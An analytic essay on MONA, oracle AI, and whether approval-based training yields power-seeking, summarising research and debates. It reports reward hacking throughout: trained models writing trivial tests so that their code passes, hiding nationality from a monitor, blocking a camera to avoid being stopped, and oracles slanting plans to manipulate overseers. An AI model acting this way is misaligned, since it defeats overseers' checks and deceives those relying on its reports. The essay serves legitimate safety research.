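As a compromise modelled on Cohen's cancer researcher, the head of the company could hold a short episode each month, rate the next part of the plan in the room, then leave to carry it out and return with the results. Each episode would end before she acted, so BoMAI would never gain from what happened outside. But she and BoMAI would together be pursuing approval for five years, with corrections along the way. If she learned from the results, her ratings would come closer to the plans' true chances of success. Worthless plans would then be less likely to be rated highest, but plan C would be more likely to be, unless she also marked down interference with the regulator.

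## How myopic optimisation with approval works and what its experiments found

BoMAI still plans ahead within an episode. Myopic optimisation removes that planning too, by training each action only on its immediate reward, but the system then learns nothing from the later benefits of preparation. In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to restore foresight by adding a reward for how useful an overseer expects each action to be later.

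### Reward hacking in one step and in several

MONA is a remedy for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns the high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user because users rate agreement highly. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a student might set an easy exam and then pass it. A step ends when the system receives a reward or a response that it could react to.

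Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step reward hacking to be much harder to catch. Early steps can weaken the checks on later ones, and long sequences can lead to situations no overseer has seen before. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice bad behaviour, so this approach fails if the behaviour goes unnoticed.

Their example of a strategy that people can't follow is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. In Go the reward is exactly right, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. If the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy with a high score could be brilliant or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which, so MONA gives up the brilliant strategies to avoid the hacks.

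### The training objective

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and strengthening whatever earns reward. Write s_i for the situation at step *i*, *a* for the action, and r_j for the reward at step *j*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[γ · r_(i+1) + γ² · r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) · r_T],

where T is the last step and γ sets how much later rewards count. Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, r(s_i, a), which is the same as setting γ to zero. MONA maximises

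r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the task, and r_A is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The forecast can look as far ahead as the user likes, even years, though the reward arrives within a single step. Companies already do something similar when they train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies.

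In Wei Dai's hospital case, BoMAI could earn more reward by keeping a sick operator talking than by sending them for treatment. MONA's objective credits the first answer only with its own reward, so the agent has no reason to lie to gain reward from later steps. It would choose a false reassurance only if the operator rated it above the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy for the original task if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. If the approval instead equals the future reward that some expert would earn, they prove that MONA does at least as well as the expert in every situation, and it can do better, because it picks the next action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Both results assume an exact forecast, however, and they think a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible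 to learn this way.

### Which control incentives the theorem removes

The main theorem applies Everitt and colleagues' test for control incentives to both kinds of training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the diagram contains the chain

action → immediate state → later states → later rewards,

and all those rewards count towards training the action. The system therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA the later rewards still exist, but they play no part in training this action, so no chain ends in them. The system has a control incentive over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, and over nothing after that.

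For an oracle, the relevant incentive is the one to influence the overseer's approval. Like BoMAI, an oracle trained with MONA could still get more reward by disguising plan C's effect on the regulator. But it would gain nothing from using this month's answer to make the overseer easier to please next month.

Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model may have learned to exploit rewards elsewhere in its training. A myopic system may also set up a hack by accident because the set-up itself earns a high reward. They give a small decision problem in which a system looking one step ahead scores 91 and a system looking two steps ahead scores −91. Examples like this prevent a simple proof that short horizons exclude multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks far less dangerous than ones that training actively searches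 for, which is plausible if long-term schemes that look good but cause harm are rare.

### A model that writes its own tests

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the last step also trained the first step.

In the coding experiment, the model read a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model, which training left unchanged, scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The model then wrote the code, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation.

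A hypothetical example shows why this encourages a multi-step hack. Suppose any set of correct tests earns a reward of 0.1, and the model's code passes 70 percent of varied tests but all trivial ones.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total that trains test-writing under ordinary reinforcement learning | Total that trains test-writing under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
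| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests, and this happened in the real experiment. After about 500 training steps, the model trained this way answered a list-sorting problem by writing code that returned the list unchanged and repeating the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs with different random seeds, MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning but wrote better code, as judged by a separate set of good tests.

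The last column of the table is a tie, so MONA doesn't favour varied tests either. The model probably wrote them because it already tended to before training, when its tests were mostly correct, though somewhat narrow. If a model had started out writing trivial tests, these rewards would not have trained it to stop.

The experiment also used an artificial prompt. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues believe this subtly affected what the model explored. Under both methods, the model could still have used a single-step hack by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer.

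### A model that summarises loan applications

In the lending experiment, the model read an invented loan application and summarised it, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A monitor, another unchanged copy of the model, penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time and nationality pointed to it every time. A decision that matched the label earned 1 and any other earned −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was

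0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Their summaries had come to convey nationality indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues checked this by changing only the nationality in each application, and the models' scores fell sharply. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect their scores. Each method had five runs.

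In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The models still conveyed it only indirectly, which suggests that the monitor was not the cause. The team suspects that Gemini already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began.

They also tested whether the hack took two coordinated steps. They gave the summaries to an unchanged Gemini model and compared its decisions with those of the trained model. Early in training, the unchanged model did nearly as well from the same summaries, so writing a slanted summary was enough and the hack was close to single-step. Later in the same run, the trained model pulled ahead because it had learned to read its own hints better than the unchanged model could, which made the hack multi-step.

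Another experiment, in which language models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of coordinating but eventually settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### Blocking the camera

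The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But if the system first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

Suppose, with invented route lengths, that the direct route takes 5 moves and the route past the camera takes 12. The direct route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the other earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so ordinary reinforcement learning chooses to block the camera. For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that does the job as intended. A first move towards the hole leaves that policy 4 moves from finishing, for a total of

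−0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95.

If a first move towards the camera leaves it 6 moves away, the total is −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. The system trained with MONA therefore heads for the hole.

Because the grid is small, Farquhar and colleagues could vary the number of steps the system looked ahead. With exact approval and a one-step horizon, the system did the task as intended, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. Removing the approval led to less hacking than very inaccurate approval did, though the system again needed a longer horizon to get anything done.

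They also tested cameras that took two or three boxes to block instead of one, and longer horizons remained safe. The longest safe horizon therefore depends on the length of the shortest hack, which designers of a real system wouldn't know and would have to estimate cautiously.

In most of these tests, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best actions directly, but they also trained a neural network on the grid and found the same contrast between the two methods, with ten runs of each. In another test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this habit. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the system from discovering the hack.

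### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues tried a source of approval that looks more objective than an overseer's opinion. In the lending task, they gave each summary to an unchanged model, which made the loan decision, and they used the result as approval for the summary. The system in training could no longer coordinate with a later version of itself, because a different model made the decision.

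Reward hacking came back. The system learned to write summaries that led the unchanged model to take nationality into account without any mention of it, and changing the nationality once again changed the decisions. The optimisation was still myopic, since each summary earned only its own immediate reward, but that reward now included the outcome of the whole task. An answer could therefore again earn reward through its effect on the world, this time by influencing the unchanged model instead of a human reader. A counterfactual oracle has the same weakness when people score its plan by carrying it out.

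MONA's protection therefore requires the overseer to approve actions based on whether they seem good in advance. An overseer who waited for results, or simulated them accurately, would learn more about which plans work but would also restore the incentive that MONA removes.

### Later evidence on learned approval and credit

The exact approval used in the grid isn't available in practice, so a real system would have to rely on an overseer that makes mistakes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced exact approval with learned approval. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between them became the reward.

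| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The bottom row comes from one of Heath's runs, which lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Heath mostly ran each configuration once, and points out that a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. So the zero in the bottom row may reflect weak training more than good oversight, and a longer run could produce either a competent system or a hacking one.

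Heath's classifiers also learned from examples in which hacking was already identified, an advantage that a real overseer might lack. Identifying hacking is easy on a grid where anyone can see a box in front of the camera, but MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when nobody can recognise the hack.

A related experiment suggests that finer credit for individual steps isn't enough by itself. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on text versions of simple grid tasks. In one task, a short route crosses a tile that costs points only when a supervisor is present, although the designers want the system to avoid it every time. The largest model they trained reached a visible reward of about 40, but only about 25 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training with a method that compares individual actions taken from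 the same position made no difference. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models never tried the safe route, so finer credit had nothing to reward.

This wasn't a test of MONA, because no overseer's forecast made the safe route attractive, but it fits the tie in the coding table. There, training step by step removed the reason to write trivial tests without giving the model a reason to write better ones, which has to come from the overseer's approval.

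In early 2025, when developers could still find and patch AI systems' reward hacks, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend using MONA. They wanted to study its drawbacks before developers needed it for more capable systems. Researchers have since built several benchmarks for reward hacking by language-model agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, cites one on exploiting test cases.

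### From hacked scores to recommended plans

The coding experiment has a close parallel in an oracle that advises someone over many sessions. Suppose the oracle advises the drug company every month and, in the first month, also proposes the checklist the company will use to rate its later advice. Ordinary reinforcement learning across the months would reward the oracle for proposing a lenient checklist. MONA would remove that incentive, provided the company judged the checklist in advance and didn't base its approval on the ratings that followed.

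The experiments measure this kind of exploitation, but not whether recommended plans include acquiring resources. The coding and lending tasks gave the model no opportunity to recommend gathering money or influence. To test for this, researchers could train the same model in both ways, ask each version for plans to reach hard goals, and count the plans that begin with acquiring resources.

Camera Dropbox comes closest to testing for instrumentally convergent behaviour, because blocking the camera is a way to avoid being stopped. MONA eliminated the blocking because the approval came from a policy for putting only one box in the hole. If the overseer had wanted both boxes in and had calculated the approval from the best policy for that goal, Farquhar and colleagues' optimality result implies that MONA would have trained the system to block the camera. With the invented route lengths, a first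 move towards the camera would earn −0.01 + 1.89 = 1.88, and the system would choose it even though it looks only one step ahead.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) similarly write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that a system trained with MONA still gains by carrying out long plans if the overseer can recognise and forecast their benefits. In the drug company example, almost any overseer could forecast the benefit of raising money to finish the trials on time.

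## Whether an overseer's approval passes instrumental steps on to the oracle

A complete written plan is a single step in MONA's sense, because the oracle receives no reward or response before it finishes writing. This holds even if the plan gives instructions for five years of fundraising, trials and purchases.

An oracle that answers one question and stops has no later rewards for myopic optimisation to cut off, so myopic training and ordinary reinforcement learning maximise the same quantity. MONA still adds Farquhar and colleagues' rule that approval must not depend on what happens when someone carries out the plan.

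A system can also do a great deal of planning within a single step. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which discusses Holden Karnofsky's version of the same method. A system without internet access thinks for five hours, in a way nobody can follow, and then proposes sending an email. An overseer scores the proposal before anyone sends the email, and training adjusts only what the system did since its previous proposal. Byrnes points out that this rewards whatever produces a good proposal, including dividing a goal into subgoals, planning ahead, inventing new strategies and predicting how the overseer will judge the result.

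So a myopically trained oracle can be a skilled long-range planner. Whether its plans include acquiring resources depends on what the overseer approves. Smaller steps would let the overseer judge more often, but the overseer would still judge with a distant goal in mind.

### Ngo's berry example

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has large costs and no clear safety benefit. Alex Turner and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, disagreed.

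Ngo's example is a system that earns points for collecting berries. A long-sighted system has the usual reasons to gather resources and avoid being stopped, because both lead to more berries. An overseer could replace the points, approving each action to the extent that she expects it to lead to more berries. If her forecasts are right, the system learns the same instrumental steps, because those are the actions she approves.

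Ngo argued that even if most ways of approving actions are harmless, this helps only if at least one of the harmless ways teaches the system to do the job. To train a system that can compete with others, the overseer has to work out which actions lead to valuable situations, and actions that gain power often do.

He also gave a general formula. Write M(s, a) for the approval of action *a* in situation *s*, and let s′ be the situation that follows. With γ as the discount rate, define a reward

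R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. In words, the reward is the approval now, minus the discounted approval of the best next action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has two days and γ is 0.9. It can pick 3 berries a day by hand, or spend the first day taking over a neighbouring field, which yields nothing that day and 10 berries the next.

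| First day's action | Approval on day one | Best approval on day two | Converted reward for day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick by hand | 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 | 3 | 5.7 − 2.7 = 3 |
| Take over the field | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

The converted reward is the number of berries picked that day. A myopic system trained on the approval takes over the field because 9 is more than 5.7. A long-sighted system trained on the berries does the same, because 0 + 0.9 × 10 is more than 3 + 0.9 × 3.

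This works for any approval function. In the discounted sum of converted rewards over a sequence of actions, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the approval added at the next, provided the system always takes the best-approved action after the first. Only the first approval remains, so each possible first action has a long-run total equal to its approval, and both kinds of training favour the same choice. Farquhar and colleagues' own optimality result starts with a task reward instead and reaches the same agreement when the approval is ideal.

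Ngo stated that the conversion can be hard to calculate when there are too many actions to check, and that it assumes the system can't influence its own training. If the system could raise its score at certain steps, long-sighted training would lead it to seek out those steps, while myopic training would not.

According to another reply in the discussion, converting approval into a reward with the formula does not show that a system will tend to gather resources. The formula also works when every action in every situation gets a random approval score, yet a system that follows random scores has no such tendency. The theorem about optimal policies and power does not resolve the question, because it counts rewards that depend only on the states visited, and the converted reward may also depend on the action.

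I think both sides are right. The formula shows that approval can teach an oracle anything a reward can, but it doesn't show that typical approval teaches power-seeking.

What the oracle learns from the overseer's approval depends on how she forms her judgements. If she forecasts progress towards a hard goal, her approval will reflect which steps she expects to help reach it.

### Errors in approval and errors in reward

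Shah accepted that perfect approval and perfect reward are equivalent. He argued for myopic training on the grounds that people make mistakes, and that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

An example shows why this could be so. Suppose a reward mistakenly gives 0.1 extra per step in a situation where the system can stay indefinitely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the mistake adds 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 to the discounted total reward for staying there, so a long-sighted system may do a great deal to reach that situation. An error of 0.1 in one action's approval can only change a choice between actions whose approvals were already within 0.1 of each other.

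In Shah's example, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles because that earned more automatic reward than finishing the race. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Similarly, if the berry collector set out to take over the world, the overseer would see this and disapprove, and the system would stop.

Ngo replied that a person assigning rewards could penalise a takeover just as well, if equally able to notice it. He also rejected measuring an error by how many situations it affects, because a small flaw in how the overseer forms her approval can distort many judgements. Shah partly agreed with the first point, but thought people are better at approving actions than at assigning rewards.

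Ngo and Shah then disagreed about how people decide what to approve. Ngo expected an overseer to judge a novel strategy by predicting its outcome and deciding how good that outcome would be. On that view, she might as well wait for the outcome, just as one can judge a speech better after hearing the audience's reaction. Shah thought that people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with that person's organs, and he doubted that they do so by comparing outcomes.

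In the drug company example, an overseer who follows the rule "we don't weaken regulators" will reject plan C however likely it is to succeed. The overseer will probably still approve plan B, because few people have a rule against raising money.

Shah conceded that an overseer training a more intelligent system would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to avoid that situation by keeping the overseer more capable than the system, for instance by having a second AI argue against the system in front of a human judge. The exchange ended with Ngo saying that the answer depended on how such assisted overseers work in practice, which he would need to think about further.

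### One judgement or many

Turner compared a reward for his having a fun day with a reward based on his approval of actions he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. If the first reward defines "fun day" imperfectly, he expects its optimal policy to be taking over the world, even though he wouldn't enjoy it. He would still expect some instrumental behaviour with approval, since he wouldn't approve of actions that broke the system. But a dangerous policy would need many partly independent judgements to favour it, and he wasn't convinced that they would.

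Ngo answered that the judgements aren't independent, because the overseer asks the same question about every action. Suppose a dangerous scheme needs ten approvals, and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly giving each one. If her errors are independent, the scheme gets through once in ten billion attempts, but if all ten approvals rest on the same forecast and are wrong together, it gets through once in ten.

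Turner also asked why a scheme that manipulates the overseer should involve seeking power, since people can manipulate each other without it. He later realised that he had been discussing how a system thinks, while Ngo had been discussing how people train it. He thought the crux was probably Ngo's claim that rewards can penalise power-seeking equally well, but he had no time to answer it.

A complete plan removes much of the protection Turner described. If the oracle prints all ten parts of a scheme in one answer, the overseer gives a single approval to the whole text. She may examine each part separately, but the training doesn't require it.

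### Six ways of constructing approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They generally expect that the more approval depends on the outcomes the system achieves, the higher the measured rewards and the lower the safety. The table applies their list to the drug company. The company's head is the overseer and, for now, cares only about getting the drug approved within five years. Plan A keeps to the present budget, B raises money and buys the supplier, and C also weakens the regulator.

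| Source of the approval | Plan favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | B | She can raise money, but would bungle the campaign against the regulator |
| The overseer predicts how useful the plan is with the AI's continued help | C if she sees why it works, otherwise B | Only benefits she can follow earn approval |
| A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | C | The forecaster sees that C works best |
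| The overseer carries out the plan in an accurate simulator or in reality | B, worded to lead her into parts of C | Her own actions produce the result |
| The AI carries out the plan in a simulator | C, unless the simulator leaves out what makes C work | The simulated result decides |
| The AI carries out the plan in reality | C | This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

Under the most cautious method, the overseer scores a plan only by what she could do with it. If her clumsy lobbying offended the regulator and cut plan C's chance to 0.50, she would forecast 0.30 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C. Farquhar and colleagues consider this method one of the safest but probably too restrictive, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have made or executed.

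They expect that basing approval on an overseer's forecast of the plan's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they did this in their main experiments. This forecast favours C, at 0.65, if the overseer understands how weakening the regulator helps and doesn't object. If she sees no connection between hiring reviewers and getting the drug approved, C looks to her like plan B with extra expenses.

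A prediction market can forecast more than the overseer, but its prices don't explain the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues describe a market for their lending task in which traders notice that a summary secretly conveys nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why it will do well. In the drug example, traders would price C at 0.65, and she could approve an attack on the regulator that she hadn't recognised.

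When the overseer carries out the plan herself, the oracle can gain by nudging her. It might advise her to "hire staff with recent experience of drug review", and she might recruit the regulator's best people without meaning to weaken it. Let *q* be the chance that this wording leads her to complete what plan C would have done, and suppose that it otherwise works as well as B. The expected result is

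0.55 + 0.10*q*,

which beats plain B for any *q* above zero. Farquhar and colleagues' lending experiment with an unchanged decision-maker produced this kind of failure.

A simulator can block some harmful plans by being incomplete. If it gives the regulator a fixed 0.60 chance of approving a drug whose trials finish, the campaign in C has no effect. B and C then both score 0.92 × 0.60 ≈ 0.55, so B comes out ahead if the campaign has any cost. A simulator that modeled officials realistically would restore C's advantage.

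Carrying out plans in the real world rewards C for its actual results and for any step that improves the recorded result. Shah suggested in 2020 that an overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions before approving each one, but this has the same problem. Ngo pointed out that if the early actions mislead the overseer about how well things turned out, she will approve all of them.

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to measure where along this list safety breaks down. Heath began with learned approval on the small grid and proposed testing the two simulator-based methods later.

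None of the six methods ranks Plan A first. The source of approval can determine whether B or C comes first, but any overseer who can see that the trials are short of money will prefer a plan that raises some.

### Steps the overseer understands and steps she misreads

The overseer knowingly endorses raising money in plan B, because she can see how it helps. Shah's defence allows for such cases, since he claimed only that approval almost never leads to instrumental steps "unless that's what the human says is correct". An overseer who would do anything to get the drug approved could endorse plan C just as knowingly.

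The overseer approves other steps because she misunderstands what they are for. MONA gives some protection here. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system that is trained to make a profit and discovers it can send ransomware by email. If developers use a scanner for malicious code as part of ordinary reinforcement learning, the system may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, even if the overseer has never thought about compression, because it doesn't look more useful to her. Similarly, an oracle gains nothing by adding a step to its plan if the overseer sees no use for the step.

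This protection is weaker when the overseer would object to a step's real purpose. The oracle then does best by giving her an innocent reason to value the step, such as by presenting a campaign against the regulator as technical dialogue. Byrnes expects the explanations in such proposals to grow more elaborate and become subtle manipulation, or outright disinformation where overseers can't check them. Farquhar and colleagues likewise warn that letting a system explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. But without an explanation, the overseer may fail to recognise a good plan.

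Byrnes nevertheless accepts Karnofsky's argument that making proposals look better than they are isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control. This offers some reassurance about the oracle's own power but less about the company's, because a misleading plan can still give its readers influence that the overseer never meant them to have.

Ngo described how an overseer's own forecasting could mislead her. A system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its planned book contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, including the propaganda, which convinces her. She then gives the first paragraph a higher score, even though the system hasn't shown her the later ones.

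An overseer who made only rough predictions would avoid this, but Ngo doubted that rough predictions would be enough for difficult work. To approve the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it, she would have to predict the design in detail, and he thought engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does. When the oracle prints a full plan, she reads the later steps, including any persuasive passages, before she scores it, so she doesn't have to predict them.

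## Whether trained models fit the designs, and what plans they recommend

The theorems about counterfactual, episodic and myopic rewards describe systems that choose whichever answer earns the most reward. Training, however, produces a neural network that did well on its training examples, and many different networks could have done equally well. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers what an oracle might learn from predicting past events whose outcomes people already know. None of these predictions affects the outcome it predicts, so the training data leave open how the oracle will treat its influence once people read its answers and act on them.

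### Different oracles with the same training score

Rubi and Johannes sort the possible results of training along several axes:

- **Factual or counterfactual.** A factual oracle predicts the real world. A counterfactual one predicts an altered world, such as one where nobody reads the answer. Here the word describes what the oracle has learned to predict, however its designers rewarded it.
- **Myopic or non-myopic.** A myopic oracle considers only the accuracy of its present prediction. A non-myopic one also considers how this answer will affect its other predictions.
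- **Consequence-blind or consequence-aware.** A consequence-blind oracle ignores every link between its prediction and the state of the world. A consequence-aware one takes those links into account when it chooses what to predict.
- **Causal or acausal.** A causal oracle considers only what its own answer brings about. An acausal one also treats its choice as evidence of what its copies and similar systems will choose.

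The four oracles below would forecast past share prices equally well, but they differ once traders read their forecasts.

| What the oracle has learned to do | Likely effect once traders read its forecasts |
|---|---|
| Predict the price as if nobody read the forecast, ignoring its own influence | Influences the price only by accident |
| Predict the real price, choosing the self-fulfilling forecast with the best expected score | Pushes the price towards a predictable value |
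| Maximise its total accuracy over all future predictions | Slants answers so that people ask more questions, and easier ones |
| Minimise its total error over all future predictions | Slants answers so that people ask fewer questions |

Two oracles that both aim for accuracy can behave differently. Suppose that announcing an 80 percent chance of an event would make its true chance 80 percent, and announcing 30 percent would make it 30 percent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the expected scores are about −0.50 and −0.61, so an oracle that maximises its expected score announces 80 percent. An oracle that reports its honest estimate has no reason to prefer either number. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the honest oracle, because both oracles have to estimate the probabilities but only the maximiser has to do further calculations with them.

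Predicting a counterfactual world doesn't by itself make an oracle consequence-blind. Someone asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman is describing a fictional world, but may still choose an answer to impress their friends. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

Erasure events rule out some possibilities, but a counterfactual oracle could still slant its answers to get easier questions later. Slanted answers are less accurate whenever an erasure event hides them, so training would discourage slanting, though perhaps slowly if the slant were slight and erasure events were rare.

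Rubi and Johannes think myopia may well be the default result of many ways of training oracles, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. Acausal reasoning could also undo its benefits. A myopic oracle might give a slightly worse answer now because doing so is evidence that its past and future copies do the same, and their choices would help its present prediction come true. Rubi and Johannes think the safest oracle would be one that ignores all the consequences of its answers, but that this kind is unlikely to arise by default.

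### Myopic training and far-sighted thinking

Ngo, Turner and Shah disagreed in 2020 about whether approval removes the reasons to seek power, but both sides accepted that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. Training rewards a system's answers without determining its reasons for giving them. An oracle that optimizes only for today's score and one that optimizes for staying in use for ten years may both give the drug company good advice today, and they would then receive the same training score.

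Anders and Alex give a reason why a model might care about more than its current episode. Training texts often refer to an AI in the singular, by its model name, and developers then train the model to have a consistent character. The model may therefore start reinforcement learning with a broad idea of what counts as itself, and pursue reward for every copy that shares its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Such an oracle would have a reason to influence later sessions even if its designers rewarded it only for the current one.

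Other motives would do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a system that wants high reward in the current episode from one that wants strong reinforcement of each action and one that wants people to deploy it whatever its reward. If the oracle wanted deployment, it might add "consult the oracle every month" to the drug company's plan. An episodic reward would give the oracle nothing for this step, so a diagram of the reward would show no incentive to add it.

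These arguments are about what training could produce. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray its partner, and it also became consistently more selfish in unrelated tests, including one about sharing money with a stranger. The experiment didn't compare reward horizons, but it is evidence against assuming that a reward affects a model's behaviour only in situations like those in training.

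### A myopic model that imitates a far-sighted author

A fully myopic model can still write far-sighted plans. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* describes the result as a simulator, which continues a text as its likely author would, and argues that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to pretraining.

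Suppose the text is a consultant's plan whose first step is to open talks with two banks and whose fourth is to buy the drug company's supplier. A model that has learned how consultants plan for companies short of money might give the words of the first step a probability of 0.5, while a model without this knowledge gives them 0.1. Their logarithmic scores are about −0.69 and −2.30. A score computed only on the next few words therefore rewards a model for representing an author's five-year aims.

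Removing the author's foresight would also remove what makes the imitation useful, since someone who asks for a five-year plan wants one based on thinking five years ahead. The imitation may also copy the author's motives. If consultants often write plans that lead clients to hire them again, an accurate imitation will too, although the model gains nothing from a second contract.

*Power seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that reinforcement learning over long horizons will turn models from simulators into systems that choose actions for their consequences, which gives them a motive to seek power. If that is right, keeping the reward's horizon short would preserve a safety advantage, but the model could still write plans like those of the far-sighted people it learned from.

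### Models that describe or take their own actions

Researchers have measured instrumental behaviour mostly in models that act, or describe how they would act, rather than in models that advise someone. In InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He and colleagues tell the model that it is an AI system with a goal and ask what it would do. The tasks test whether the model would evade shutdown, hack computer systems, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, strategically appear aligned or deceive people.

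Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. In the last stage, a program checked the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding and rewarded correct ones. GPT-4o scored each InstrumentalEval response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

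| Stage of training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first row and the last, the model stopped showing instrumental behaviour on 13 tasks and started showing it on 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental behaviour fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent between the same two stages.

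Training that rewards one checked answer has a short horizon, but during it the rate of instrumental behaviour first rose and then fell by about three-quarters. The short horizon alone therefore didn't determine the rate. Alparslan and colleagues had no comparison model trained with a longer horizon, and they caution that the final model may simply express such reasoning less often. The scoring is also uncertain. A second judging model's scores matched GPT-4o's on 88 percent of the final model's responses but only 55 percent at step 200, where the measured rate peaked.

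Two other tests let models act in simulated workplaces. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and can take credits from another team without the required approval. A program checked the state of the system afterwards. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

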